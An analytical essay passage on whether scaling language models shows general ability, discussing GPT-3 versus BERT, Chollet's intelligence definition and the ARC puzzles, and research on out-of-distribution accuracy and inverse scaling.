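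The other possibility is that GPT-3 could work out the rules of any formal system from examples. It would then need the examples, because they would define the symbols. Ordinary addition is a poor test of this ability, since a model may already know it. A better test would use an invented operation. The prompt might give 3 ⊕ 4 = 8 and 10 ⊕ 5 = 16, then ask for 20 ⊕ 7. A model that had worked out the rule would answer 28, while one that had only recognised something like addition would answer 27.

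Learning new rules from a prompt would be a remarkable ability in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had it. The dilemma shows that we can't determine whether a model has this ability from its success at ordinary sums, though it doesn't settle whether GPT-3 has it.

### Why an invented word was more telling

One small test in the paper came closer to what nostalgebraist wanted. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definition of a made-up word and asked it to use the word in a sentence. When they defined "to screeg" as to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other" for several minutes and then ate ice cream.

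If a word is really new, a model has to work out its meaning from the prompt. Linguists use similar tests to study how children learn words, and earlier language models had done poorly on them. The blogger therefore found the result more remarkable than most of the benchmark scores, and was baffled by the researchers' lack of interest in it. They ran some 40 other tasks on models of every size, but tried this one on a handful of words and calculated no score.

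The test was too small to prove much. The post reports six successes out of six for GPT-3, but the researchers wrote the first sentence themselves as an example, so GPT-3 produced only five. It could also write acceptable sentences using little of each definition. For "Gigamuru", a type of Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about a present from an uncle that the narrator loves to play at home, which would suit any instrument. A larger test with more demanding definitions, run on small models too, could have shown whether scale made the difference.

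### Replies and retractions

Some readers objected in the comments that it is easy to call a result unsurprising afterwards. One asked what the blogger would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters. The blogger answered that it would model language better and score higher on benchmarks, and that fine-tuned systems would keep their lead. The reader replied that this only meant expecting existing trends to continue to some unknown degree, and that nobody had predicted the shape of the curves. On several tasks, performance had stayed flat for most sizes and then jumped. In three-digit addition, for example, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and GPT-3 got 80%. The blogger thought most of the other apparent jumps were noise.

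Another reader had expected scaling to work but also suspected some hidden limit. Because of GPT-3, this reader's estimate of the probability that language models could be scaled up rose from about 60% to 90%.

These objections weaken the claim that the results weren't evidence of anything. Unless people say in advance what they expect, nobody can work out how much a result should change their minds. The jump in addition accuracy was also far from routine. But those who saw general reasoning in GPT-3 hadn't predicted the curves either, so the lack of predictions weakens their reading too.

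The comparison with BERT also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because BERT was fine-tuned for the tasks while GPT-3 was only prompted. A smaller GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters, almost exactly the size of BERT-Large, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With 32 examples per task, it averaged 56.2 on SuperGLUE's development data, about 13 points below the fine-tuned BERT-Large's test score. Size can't explain this gap, but fine-tuning probably explains much of it, along with BERT's use of context on both sides of a word. If prompting put the full-size GPT-3 at a similar disadvantage, its near tie with BERT greatly understates what the extra parameters added.

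In the comments, the blogger accepted that the comparison between GPT-3 and BERT was unequal. GPT-3 had less data for each task, and one copy could do all of them, whereas BERT needs a separately tuned copy for each. But the difference in data was smaller than it sounds, because some SuperGLUE tasks have only a few hundred training examples.

In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, arguing that the paper had caused a lot of confusion by using "meta-learning" to mean picking up tasks from a prompt, and that the researchers had spent too little time getting GPT-3 to do things no model had done before. It was still underwhelming, in nostalgebraist's view, that a model of this size could do as well as BERT, and the result was if anything an argument against prompting.

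Other claims had to go. It was wrong to call the paper about the least interesting one imaginable on transformers, because GPT-3 was a much bigger step up in size than earlier models, and it is useful to know what happens at such a size even if the answer is nothing new. The post had also been too confident that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, and had wrongly treated this as the consensus. (The blogger still believed it.)

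Nostalgebraist's biggest misjudgement was to assume in 2020 that nobody would use prompting in practice, and that OpenAI was reporting the scores only to shed light on the model. OpenAI then released GPT-3 as a service that people used through prompts, which "blindsided" the blogger. For someone with thousands of small, varied tasks, a prompted model that only matches BERT may still be far more useful than a tuned one. Benchmark averages don't measure this usefulness at all, though it doesn't show that the model can handle unfamiliar tasks.

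### Food at the end of the maze

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a follow-up mainly about this handicap, argued that prompting is a bad way to find out what a model can do. Pretraining rewards a model for guessing how a text continues, and many texts are by people who make mistakes, so the best guess is sometimes a wrong answer. Fine-tuning rewards right answers directly, much like putting food at the end of a maze to find out whether a mouse can solve it.

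This may explain the arithmetic puzzle. Fifty correct sums in a row are a sign that the writer is careful, so the most likely continuation is another correct sum. GPT-3's score could therefore rise with more examples even if they taught it nothing about addition.

According to nostalgebraist, prompting understates what a model can do, because the model may not produce an answer it is capable of giving. On this view, prompting can also exaggerate the benefit of scale, since larger models are better at inferring what the prompt's writer wants, and people mistake this for greater skill at the task.

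Experiments by janus, another pseudonymous writer, support the idea that examples often serve to identify the task. When GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it had often just repeated the French or started a new line instead of attempting a translation. In a comment on the essay, janus reported that GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when given a description of the task, and 50% of the time when given ten examples. A prompt written like documentation for Python code raised this to 76% without any examples, so GPT-3 must already have had the ability.

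The comparison with BERT therefore led nostalgebraist to conclude that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its prompted scores suggested, or parameters equivalent to 499 extra copies of BERT had added hardly any intelligence. The blogger wrote in a draft that nobody knew which was true, but before publishing it learned of P-tuning, which finds a good prompt by training, and added a correction. With P-tuning, GPT models did about as well on SuperGLUE as BERT models of similar size. But the blogger knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3, so the most informative comparison was still missing.

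The commenter evhub pointed out that fine-tuning might also fail to bring out an ability the model has. The blogger agreed that a fine-tuned model's score is only a lower bound on its ability, but argued that training at least pushes the model towards using whatever abilities would help.

The essay's author accepted that loss would keep falling with more data and computation, perhaps indefinitely, and that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of all human abilities, but doubted that affordable increases in scale would make models smarter fast enough to matter. In this view, scale mostly improves the reliability of abilities that small models already have, with almost no sudden gains. Another correction weakened the claim about sudden gains, because early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, showed performance on some tasks improving abruptly at around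 100 billion parameters.

The essay also predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and that their abstract reasoning would achieve little. Progress since then has proved this wrong. But developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, so we can't infer from the failed forecast how much of the progress came from size.

### What a cheap specialist can show

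The comparison with BERT depends on a principle that neither post states. A small system tuned for one task can pick up regularities specific to that task, including accidental ones. Its score therefore shows how well a system can do without any general ability. If a huge model only equals that score, we don't need general ability to explain its result. Only a clearly higher score, or good scores across many different tasks, would be evidence of general ability.

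Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of models with a general method would clearly beat the specialist, but only 5% of models that rely on shortcuts would. A clear win then multiplies the odds that a model has a general method by 12, while the lack of one multiplies them by 40/95, or about 0.42. But if prompting hides so much ability that only 10% of the general models would win, the lack of a win multiplies the odds by 90/95, or about 0.95, and is almost no evidence. GPT-3's lead of less than three points over BERT-Large is not a clear win, but because prompting handicaps GPT-3, the result is not much evidence against general ability either.

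The small tuned system used for comparison must also be a strong one. BERT-Large is only one such system, and a better one might find more shortcuts. On COPA, GPT-3 scored 92% and BERT-Large 70.6%, but T5 held the record with 94.8%. T5 is a tuned model with 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, and GPT-3's score looks much less remarkable beside T5's than beside BERT-Large's.

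GPT-3's breadth is a better argument for its generality. A shortcut for resolving pronouns is of little use for choosing the more likely cause of an event, and GPT-3 did both well without any change to its parameters. But this argument depends on how varied the tasks are, and the training text may have included examples similar to all eight.

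## The view that only unfamiliar tasks can show generalisation

GPT-3's good scores on many different tasks are less impressive if developers could prepare for all of them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, raised this objection to SuperGLUE in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), half a year before GPT-3 appeared. He argued that adding more known tasks to a benchmark doesn't change the kind of thing it measures. Developers can still prepare for each task, and a model can draw on what it learned in pretraining. On this view, comparing GPT-3 with BERT can't show which generalises better, because either could have got its score from familiar material, GPT-3 from the web and BERT from SuperGLUE's training examples.

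### How to buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill at any known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. IBM's engineers built knowledge into Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. With training data, the extreme case is a system that is just a table of situations with the right response to each. It deals with a new situation by copying the response to the most similar entry. Developers can generate as many situations from a video game as they like, so a big enough table could play the game at any level. But adding entries doesn't help with situations that differ much from every entry in the table.

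In people, skill is a sign of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for much else. A machine can become skilled without those broader abilities by training heavily on one task. OpenAI's program Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It had learned to play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when the public got access to it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways of beating it within days.

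Chollet therefore wants to test systems on tasks that are new to both the systems and their developers. Developers who had seen a task might solve it themselves and write the solution into the program, and the program's success would then show only the developers' intelligence.

This argument shows that a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of generalisation, since a system with a general method and one prepared specifically for that task could both achieve it. But it doesn't rule out size as evidence. If larger models did better on tasks nobody had prepared them for, we could reasonably expect the same of the next large model before testing it, though we would need unfamiliar tasks to discover that pattern.

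### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on those we value more.

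All the terms except skill depend on the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that one could derive from the system's initial state, before practice. Experience is the relevant, new information the system receives during practice, relative to that program's length. Information that a slow learner needs to receive several times counts each time. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program still missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that handles every practice case. If that simplest program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task provides no evidence about generalisation.

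Suppose three systems all end up with a score of 90% at a new card game. The other numbers are invented too.

| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Difficulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns in 20 hands | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| Learns in 2,000 hands | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Has the strategy built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first two systems start with equally little knowledge, but the first is five times as efficient as the second. The third needs hardly any practice but still ranks last, because its built-in knowledge increases the denominator and also makes the game easier for that system, which reduces the numerator.

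Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that performs a given task. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, which rules out most comparisons between language models and people.

Under the definition, size alone doesn't count against a model, since knowledge irrelevant to the task has almost no effect on how the model is rated. GPT-3's French, for example, would not matter in a puzzle about shapes. But relevant knowledge from pretraining does count, so when GPT-3 adds three-digit numbers after 50 examples, its experience of addition includes all the sums in its training text.

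Chollet also rejects the idea that the most compact account of past data is the one that generalises, an idea that is an important part of Gwern's case for scale. In his example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and the point 0.15 has the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is that points above zero are "true" and the rest are "false". This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

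This proves only that the shortest rule can fail. If −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. Gwern's argument is also about huge and varied bodies of text, which far fewer simple rules can fit than can fit two points.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published a test along with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. One rule extends a diagonal line until it meets a red obstacle and bounces off. Another selects the shape that appears most often. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to choose the size of the second grid and draw it. The test-taker has three attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is right.

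The design is meant to control each part of the definition. The puzzles involve no language and require only knowledge that people may be born with, such as what an object is, how to count small numbers and what "inside" means. Three examples leave little room for practice. Every task has its own rule, and people wrote most of the tasks by hand because developers could work out how a task-generating program operates. Some tasks stay hidden from developers.

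These precautions were not enough. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the entries in a 2020 competition together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. The organisers had also used the same 100 hidden tasks in four competitions and given out about 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the tasks.

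The second version, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder to find by blind search. A task may combine several rules, require steps that each use the result of the last, or apply a rule differently depending on something else in the grid. These tasks were meant to test compositional generalisation, which means solving new problems by combining familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. The researchers tried candidate tasks on 407 people and kept only the tasks that at least two people had solved.

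Both versions marked answers only as right or wrong, which reveals little about efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found systems with similar accuracy that differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Chollet had listed this kind of marking among ARC's weaknesses in 2019, and suggested measuring how much feedback a test-taker needs to solve a task reliably.

The third version comes closer to that. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The puzzles are now turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions or stated goal. The player must act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level compares the number of actions a fairly good human player took with the number the player took, and squares the ratio. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets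 1%.

Counting actions measures experience within the game. It leaves out everything the system learned beforehand and any computation between moves.

### Comparing models with people

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and the founder of Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar view without a formal definition. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

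Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most of us would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers collect every competition problem and generate variations. He also suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks with the benchmarks in mind. That might explain why a model that does well on hard tests can fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first while fixing the second.

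One reply is that people start with a great deal of prior knowledge from evolution. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, which our ancestors never did, so he concludes that people probably just have a better way of learning. This doesn't quite follow, because innate knowledge could help with mathematics even though mathematics is recent. Chollet thinks people are born with some sense of number, space and purpose, and that this knowledge is the source of their ability to generalise.

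Sutskever was sure that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but doubted that it would transform everything. After headlines about the end of scaling, he clarified on 28 November that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He has a better method of learning in mind but would not describe it. In late August 2026, one of his investors said his company's first model was about to appear, while Sutskever kept silent (Globes, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

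His remarks were an expert's impression of the models of 2025. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, an essay for the AI research group Q Labs, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) estimate that people are a million times more sample-efficient than models, meaning that they need that much less data to learn. The estimate uses these rough figures.

| | Person | Language model |
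|---|---|---|
| Tokens learned from | 200 million | 30 trillion |
| Parameters | 100 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1 for every 500,000 parameters | 20 |

The token counts alone give a ratio of 150,000, well short of a million. The figures for people also count each synapse, or connection between nerve cells, as one parameter. The only experience they include is language, which leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and they also omit whatever evolution contributed.

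A more serious problem is that the two learners don't end up with the same skills. Chollet insists on comparing systems at the same level of skill on the same tasks, but nobody who has heard 200 million tokens knows as many facts as a model trained on 30 trillion. Sutskever grants that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but thinks the teenager knows those things more deeply. A fair comparison would measure how much text a model needs to match a person at the things that person can do, which might be far less than 30 trillion tokens.

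Even if the gap is real, it isn't necessarily an argument against scale. Vegesna and colleagues think models learn inefficiently partly because they have too few parameters for the amount of text they are trained on. They propose making models thousands of times larger and training them repeatedly on the same data. But the scaling law behind this proposal predicts loss, not success on unfamiliar tasks.

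### Preparing for the unfamiliar

A test stops being unfamiliar once developers can train for it, and hiding the questions doesn't prevent this if they resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much or how far that training raised its score.

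For the third version, the foundation made 110 hidden games that deliberately differ from the 25 public ones. It doesn't rank systems on the public games, and it showed why by releasing a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also keeps systems with ARC-specific aids off its official ranking. One such aid raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Developers can still train on thousands of invented games that come without instructions, so a high score is weaker evidence of generalisation the longer the test has been in use.

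The choice of tasks also affects what a low score means. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, every version of ARC is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". This is partly why models score low at release, as when leading models got less than 1% on the third version. The ARC Prize Foundation also rejects tasks that people can't do, including any that machines might do well. Chollet notes that people are good at finding short routes through a set of points, but do worse than a very simple rule when they have to find the longest route. A test full of such problems would make people look like poor generalisers. Chollet chose human abilities as the standard on purpose, but as a result ARC can only show where machines do worse than people.

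The statement that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games is also easy to misread, because a game qualified if two of the ten people who tried it finished it. On ARC-AGI-2, people failed about a third of the test items they attempted.

Success on ARC might also show only an aptitude for ARC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition of intelligence tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. Chollet conceded in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything else. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions the definition itself. It accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that.

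### Fast learners are not always robust

A model that learns from few examples might also cope well when conditions change, because it has had less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, using 14 datasets covering three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They called a model more sample-efficient if it needed fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy on familiar data, and more robust if it did better on unfamiliar data than another model with the same accuracy on familiar data.

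One study compared five sizes of BERT. Larger models were more sample-efficient on all three tasks, but on average they were more robust only at judging reviews. Pretraining on more text also improved sample efficiency on all three tasks, and average robustness on two of them. Fine-tuning with natural-language prompts improved both sample efficiency and robustness, but only when training examples were scarce.

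In one case, larger models were less robust. When researchers trained models on single sentences from film reviews and tested them on whole paragraphs, the larger ones did better on sentences but no better on paragraphs.

Chollet's definition is consistent with these results, because it gives no credit for learning a task quickly if the test requires nothing beyond the practice cases. The results are a bigger problem for anyone who takes people's ability to learn from fewer examples as proof that they generalise better, since generalisation has to be measured separately. They are also evidence against treating model size as a general sign of robustness, but only weak evidence about today's models, because the largest model compared was BERT-Large.

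## Whether better prediction of familiar text carries over to unfamiliar tests

Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text like its training data. They support claims about unfamiliar tasks only if a model with lower loss on familiar text also does better on those tasks. People who infer general ability from scale usually take this for granted, though those who trust only unfamiliar tests tend to doubt it.

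### What theory guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a system can do when the data change. Their theorem covers systems that sort items into two classes, such as spam filters. A developer trains a filter on the email of existing users and then gives it to a new user, whose email is different. For any filter h,

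ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + d/2 + λ

The first two symbols are the filter's error rates on new and old email. The term d/2 measures the distance between the two kinds of email. Two filters may disagree more often on one kind than on the other, and d/2 is the largest such difference in disagreement rates for any pair of filters the chosen design could produce. The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates on old and new email that any single filter of that design could achieve.

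Suppose our filter misclassifies 6% of old email, d/2 is 10 percentage points, and the best shared filter misclassifies 1% of old email and 3% of new email. The two filters can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 7% of old email. Adding d/2 means they disagree on at most 17% of new email. Adding the 3% of new email that the best shared filter gets wrong, our filter misclassifies at most 20% of new email.

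If our filter made no mistakes on old email, the limit would still be 14%. Scaling laws are evidence only about the 6% error rate on old email. More email from the same users doesn't change how their email differs from the new user's, or whether one filter could suit everybody. If the new user wants the newsletters that all the others report as spam, λ is large, and training on old email can't produce a filter that works well for both the new user and the others.

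A bigger filter can represent more rules, so λ may fall, but it also has more pairs of rules that might disagree, so the distance may grow. Training on more varied email could reduce the distance, but that changes the training distribution as well as the amount of data.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the error rate, so the new user might see a rate of only 2%. It doesn't apply directly to language models, which choose among thousands of tokens. It gives no reason to expect a low-loss model to fail, but it does show that good results on familiar data don't guarantee good results on other data.

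### Two rules that fit equally well

The earlier shopping problems show how the guarantee can become useless. Among problems that contain "altogether", the share that require subtraction rises from 2% in the training data to 90% in the new data. One rule is to add whenever the word appears. Another is to choose the operation based on the situation described, which gives the wrong answer on 2% of problems.

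| Rule | Right on familiar problems | Right on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Add whenever "altogether" appears | 98% | 10% |
| Work out the operation from the situation | 98% | 98% |

The two rules disagree on at most 4% of familiar problems and at least 88% of new ones, so the distance is at least 84 percentage points. If these are the only two rules available, λ is 4%, and the limit for the word rule is at least 2 + 84 + 4 = 90%, which is exactly how often it fails.

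Supporters of scale can reasonably reply that a model must handle some of the exceptions to get more than 98% of the familiar problems right, so further reductions in loss favour the careful rule. This is Gwern's argument that the last small improvements require the most reasoning. It holds only if the training data contain exceptions. Without them, the word rule would score 100% and the careful rule 98%, so a developer who chose the better predictor would choose the wrong rule.

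Teney, Oh and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). Giving a model one more misleading cue can reduce its loss on familiar data and raise it on unfamiliar data. They also point out that more samples from a biased source are still biased. A hundred times as many word problems from the same textbooks would contain the same proportion of exceptions.

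### A nearly constant gap in loss

Lower loss on one kind of text has often meant lower loss on others. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported early evidence of this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages linked from Reddit, then also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. As model size increased, the loss on each of these fell in parallel with the loss on the training source, and the small gap between them grew only very slowly.

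If the gap in loss between two kinds of text were exactly constant, each improvement on one would carry over in full to the other. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.0 on web pages and 3.4 on books. A larger model with a loss of 2.5 on web pages would have a loss of 2.9 on books, and its perplexity would be about 39% lower on both.

Kaplan and colleagues also compared fully trained models of different sizes with a single large model at different points in its training. Models with the same loss on web pages had about the same loss on the other texts. Knowing a model's size therefore added almost nothing to predictions of its loss on the other texts once its loss on web pages was known, which is the screening off described earlier.

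This is good evidence about ordinary English prose, but the test texts were not very unfamiliar, because a collection of web pages already contains book reviews, encyclopaedic articles and fiction. The measurements are also average losses, so they could hide a failure at some rare kind of reasoning.

Later work measures the relationship separately for each pair of text types. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) aims to predict a model's loss on one type of text from its loss on another, for example using loss on web text to predict loss on computer code or on the right answers to a multiple-choice test. It gives each type its own scaling law, with its own irreducible loss, the level below which loss cannot fall. A constant gap between the two losses is therefore a special case, because they can differ in both their minimum and how fast they approach it.

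### Accuracy on the line

Most people care more about right answers than about loss. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mainly to classify images. They tested each model on images from its training source and on images that differed, such as satellite pictures from later years or wildlife photographs from new cameras.

They plotted the two accuracies against each other after a probit transformation. This replaces an accuracy with a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the transformation, they found that many shifts follow a straight line:

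Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

If a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar data would get about 76% on the new data, and one with 97.7% would get about 92%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model stays ahead, and we can predict its accuracy on the new data.

The fit was often nearly perfect. For a remade version of ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same lines as modern networks. In the experiments, varying model size, training time or the amount of data from the same source only moved models along the line. Provided that scale improves accuracy on familiar data, this evidence is about as favourable to scale as it could be.

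The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues can't explain this regularity. It lets us predict accuracy on a new test only when that accuracy must be close to accuracy on the familiar one, but Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on new tests was predictable even when the two were far apart.

They offered a simple model instead. Each class is a cloud of points in a space with a very large number of dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. A linear classifier uses a point's position along only one direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the move hardly affects it. The shift may also bring the clouds closer together or spread them out, but this affects all the classifiers in the same way, so their order stays the same.

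Even in 2021 there were exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a dataset in which models look for tumours in tissue images and the unfamiliar images come from a different hospital. Models that got 95% right on familiar images got anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the unfamiliar ones. The line also fit poorly for small photographs with added random noise, where it accounted for only 44% of the variation.

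Later studies have partly confirmed the pattern. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that where accuracies follow a line, the rate at which two models agree with each other does too, which lets people estimate accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* shows the same effect in very simple linear classifiers.

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection* (2023), Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models with 3 million to 600 million parameters. Larger models and larger pretraining datasets generally gave better results on unfamiliar images. In one test, models had to recognise everyday objects in an unfamiliar style of picture. A standard smaller network with the best available training method reached 64.7% accuracy, and the best large model reached 87.4% with ordinary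 training. Accuracy on familiar images was highly correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar ones, but only among models that scored high on familiar images.

### When somebody chooses the test to be hard

Miller and colleagues' explanation depends on the data shifting in a random direction. An adversary who knows the classifiers can move the clouds of data points along exactly the direction they rely on. Models that are equally accurate on familiar data may then perform very differently, depending on their training. So we can't expect a result for natural shifts, such as a new camera, to hold for adversarial ones.

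*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as their loss on the training objective falls. Entrants had to show results for GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organisers then ran the tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including private models that entrants could not have used. They awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions, though none met the criteria for the two highest prizes.

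| Task | What the model must do | What it tends to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence that contains a typing error | Correct the error |
| Redefine | Answer a question in which π means 462 | Use the usual value of π |
| NeQA | Answer a question after somebody has inserted "not" | Answer the original question |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet won | Judge it by whether it won |

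People's answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time in a sample of at least 50 items from each winning task.

A model that has learned more about English may be more likely to predict "priors" instead of "prios", which helps with nearly all text but not when the task is to copy a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues suggest other causes of failure on other tasks, such as imitating bad reasoning in the training text or doing an easier task that resembles the real one.

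The contest shows that better prediction can make a model worse at a simple task, but not how often this happens, because the entrants were looking for failures and could win money by finding them.

The trends were also unreliable. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tests on larger models in which performance on six of the eleven tasks fell with size and then rose again. With one solved example in the prompt, performance on every task either followed this U shape or stayed flat. When the example also included the reasoning, performance on many tasks improved steadily with size.

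One plausible explanation is that a medium-sized model has learned the easy, wrong task but not the real one, while a small model has learned neither and guesses. An example in the prompt would then help by showing which task is meant. The recoveries are strong evidence against treating inverse scaling as a permanent limit. But a flat trend does not show that larger models do better, and performance can also improve with scale at first and then get worse, as it did on a task where models had to ignore an instruction planted in the input.

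The models discussed so far date from 2023 or earlier. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) applies the idea to newer models that reason at length before answering, using tasks designed so that more reasoning lowers accuracy.

### Failures that nobody designed

Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can also move in opposite directions in ordinary datasets. Teney and colleagues returned to the Camelyon17 tissue images. They took ten networks that differed only in the random start of their training, retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, and repeated this with different random starts. In nearly every network, more passes gave slightly higher accuracy on familiar hospitals and lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they used a method that forces models to rely on different features of the images.

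The same conflict appeared, to varying degrees, in four of the five other datasets tested. One contains research papers from different periods, and another contains pictures of birds in which the background is a misleading clue to the species.

Earlier studies may have missed the conflict because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph, the downward slopes disappeared. The remaining models had similar accuracy on familiar data but widely varying accuracy on unfamiliar data, much as an earlier large study had reported. Researchers who keep only the models with the best accuracy on familiar data will miss any discarded model that did better on unfamiliar data.

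Teney and colleagues suggest that the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data depends on the size of the shift. After a small shift, most cues still work, and the first is a good guide to the second. After a larger shift, some cues mislead the model, so the two may be unrelated or move in opposite directions. After an extreme shift, almost nothing the model has learned is useful. They call this ordering informal, and it is hard to apply in advance because the size of a shift depends on which cues the model uses.

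These experiments varied how long models were trained and which features they used, but not model size. They are therefore evidence against choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar data alone, but only indirect evidence against treating scale as evidence of generalisation.

### Seven unfamiliar tests for one skill

People often test a language model on one unfamiliar dataset and conclude that it generalises. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, from December 2025, examines whether success on one unfamiliar dataset predicts success on another. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers used OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and OLMo2 models with 7 to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested it on the other dataset and six more.

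Three of the test sets are ordinary collections from other sources, such as science exams. The other three are adversarial. HANS, for instance, contains sentences on which simple shortcuts fail, and PAWS contains sentence pairs that use nearly the same words but sometimes differ in meaning. The researchers left out pairs whose relation was neutral, so guessing would score 50% on every test set.

Here are some of the average accuracies, in per cent, after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples.

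| Model | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI | SciTail (science exams) | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 94.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 90.6 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 80.4 | 61.4 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

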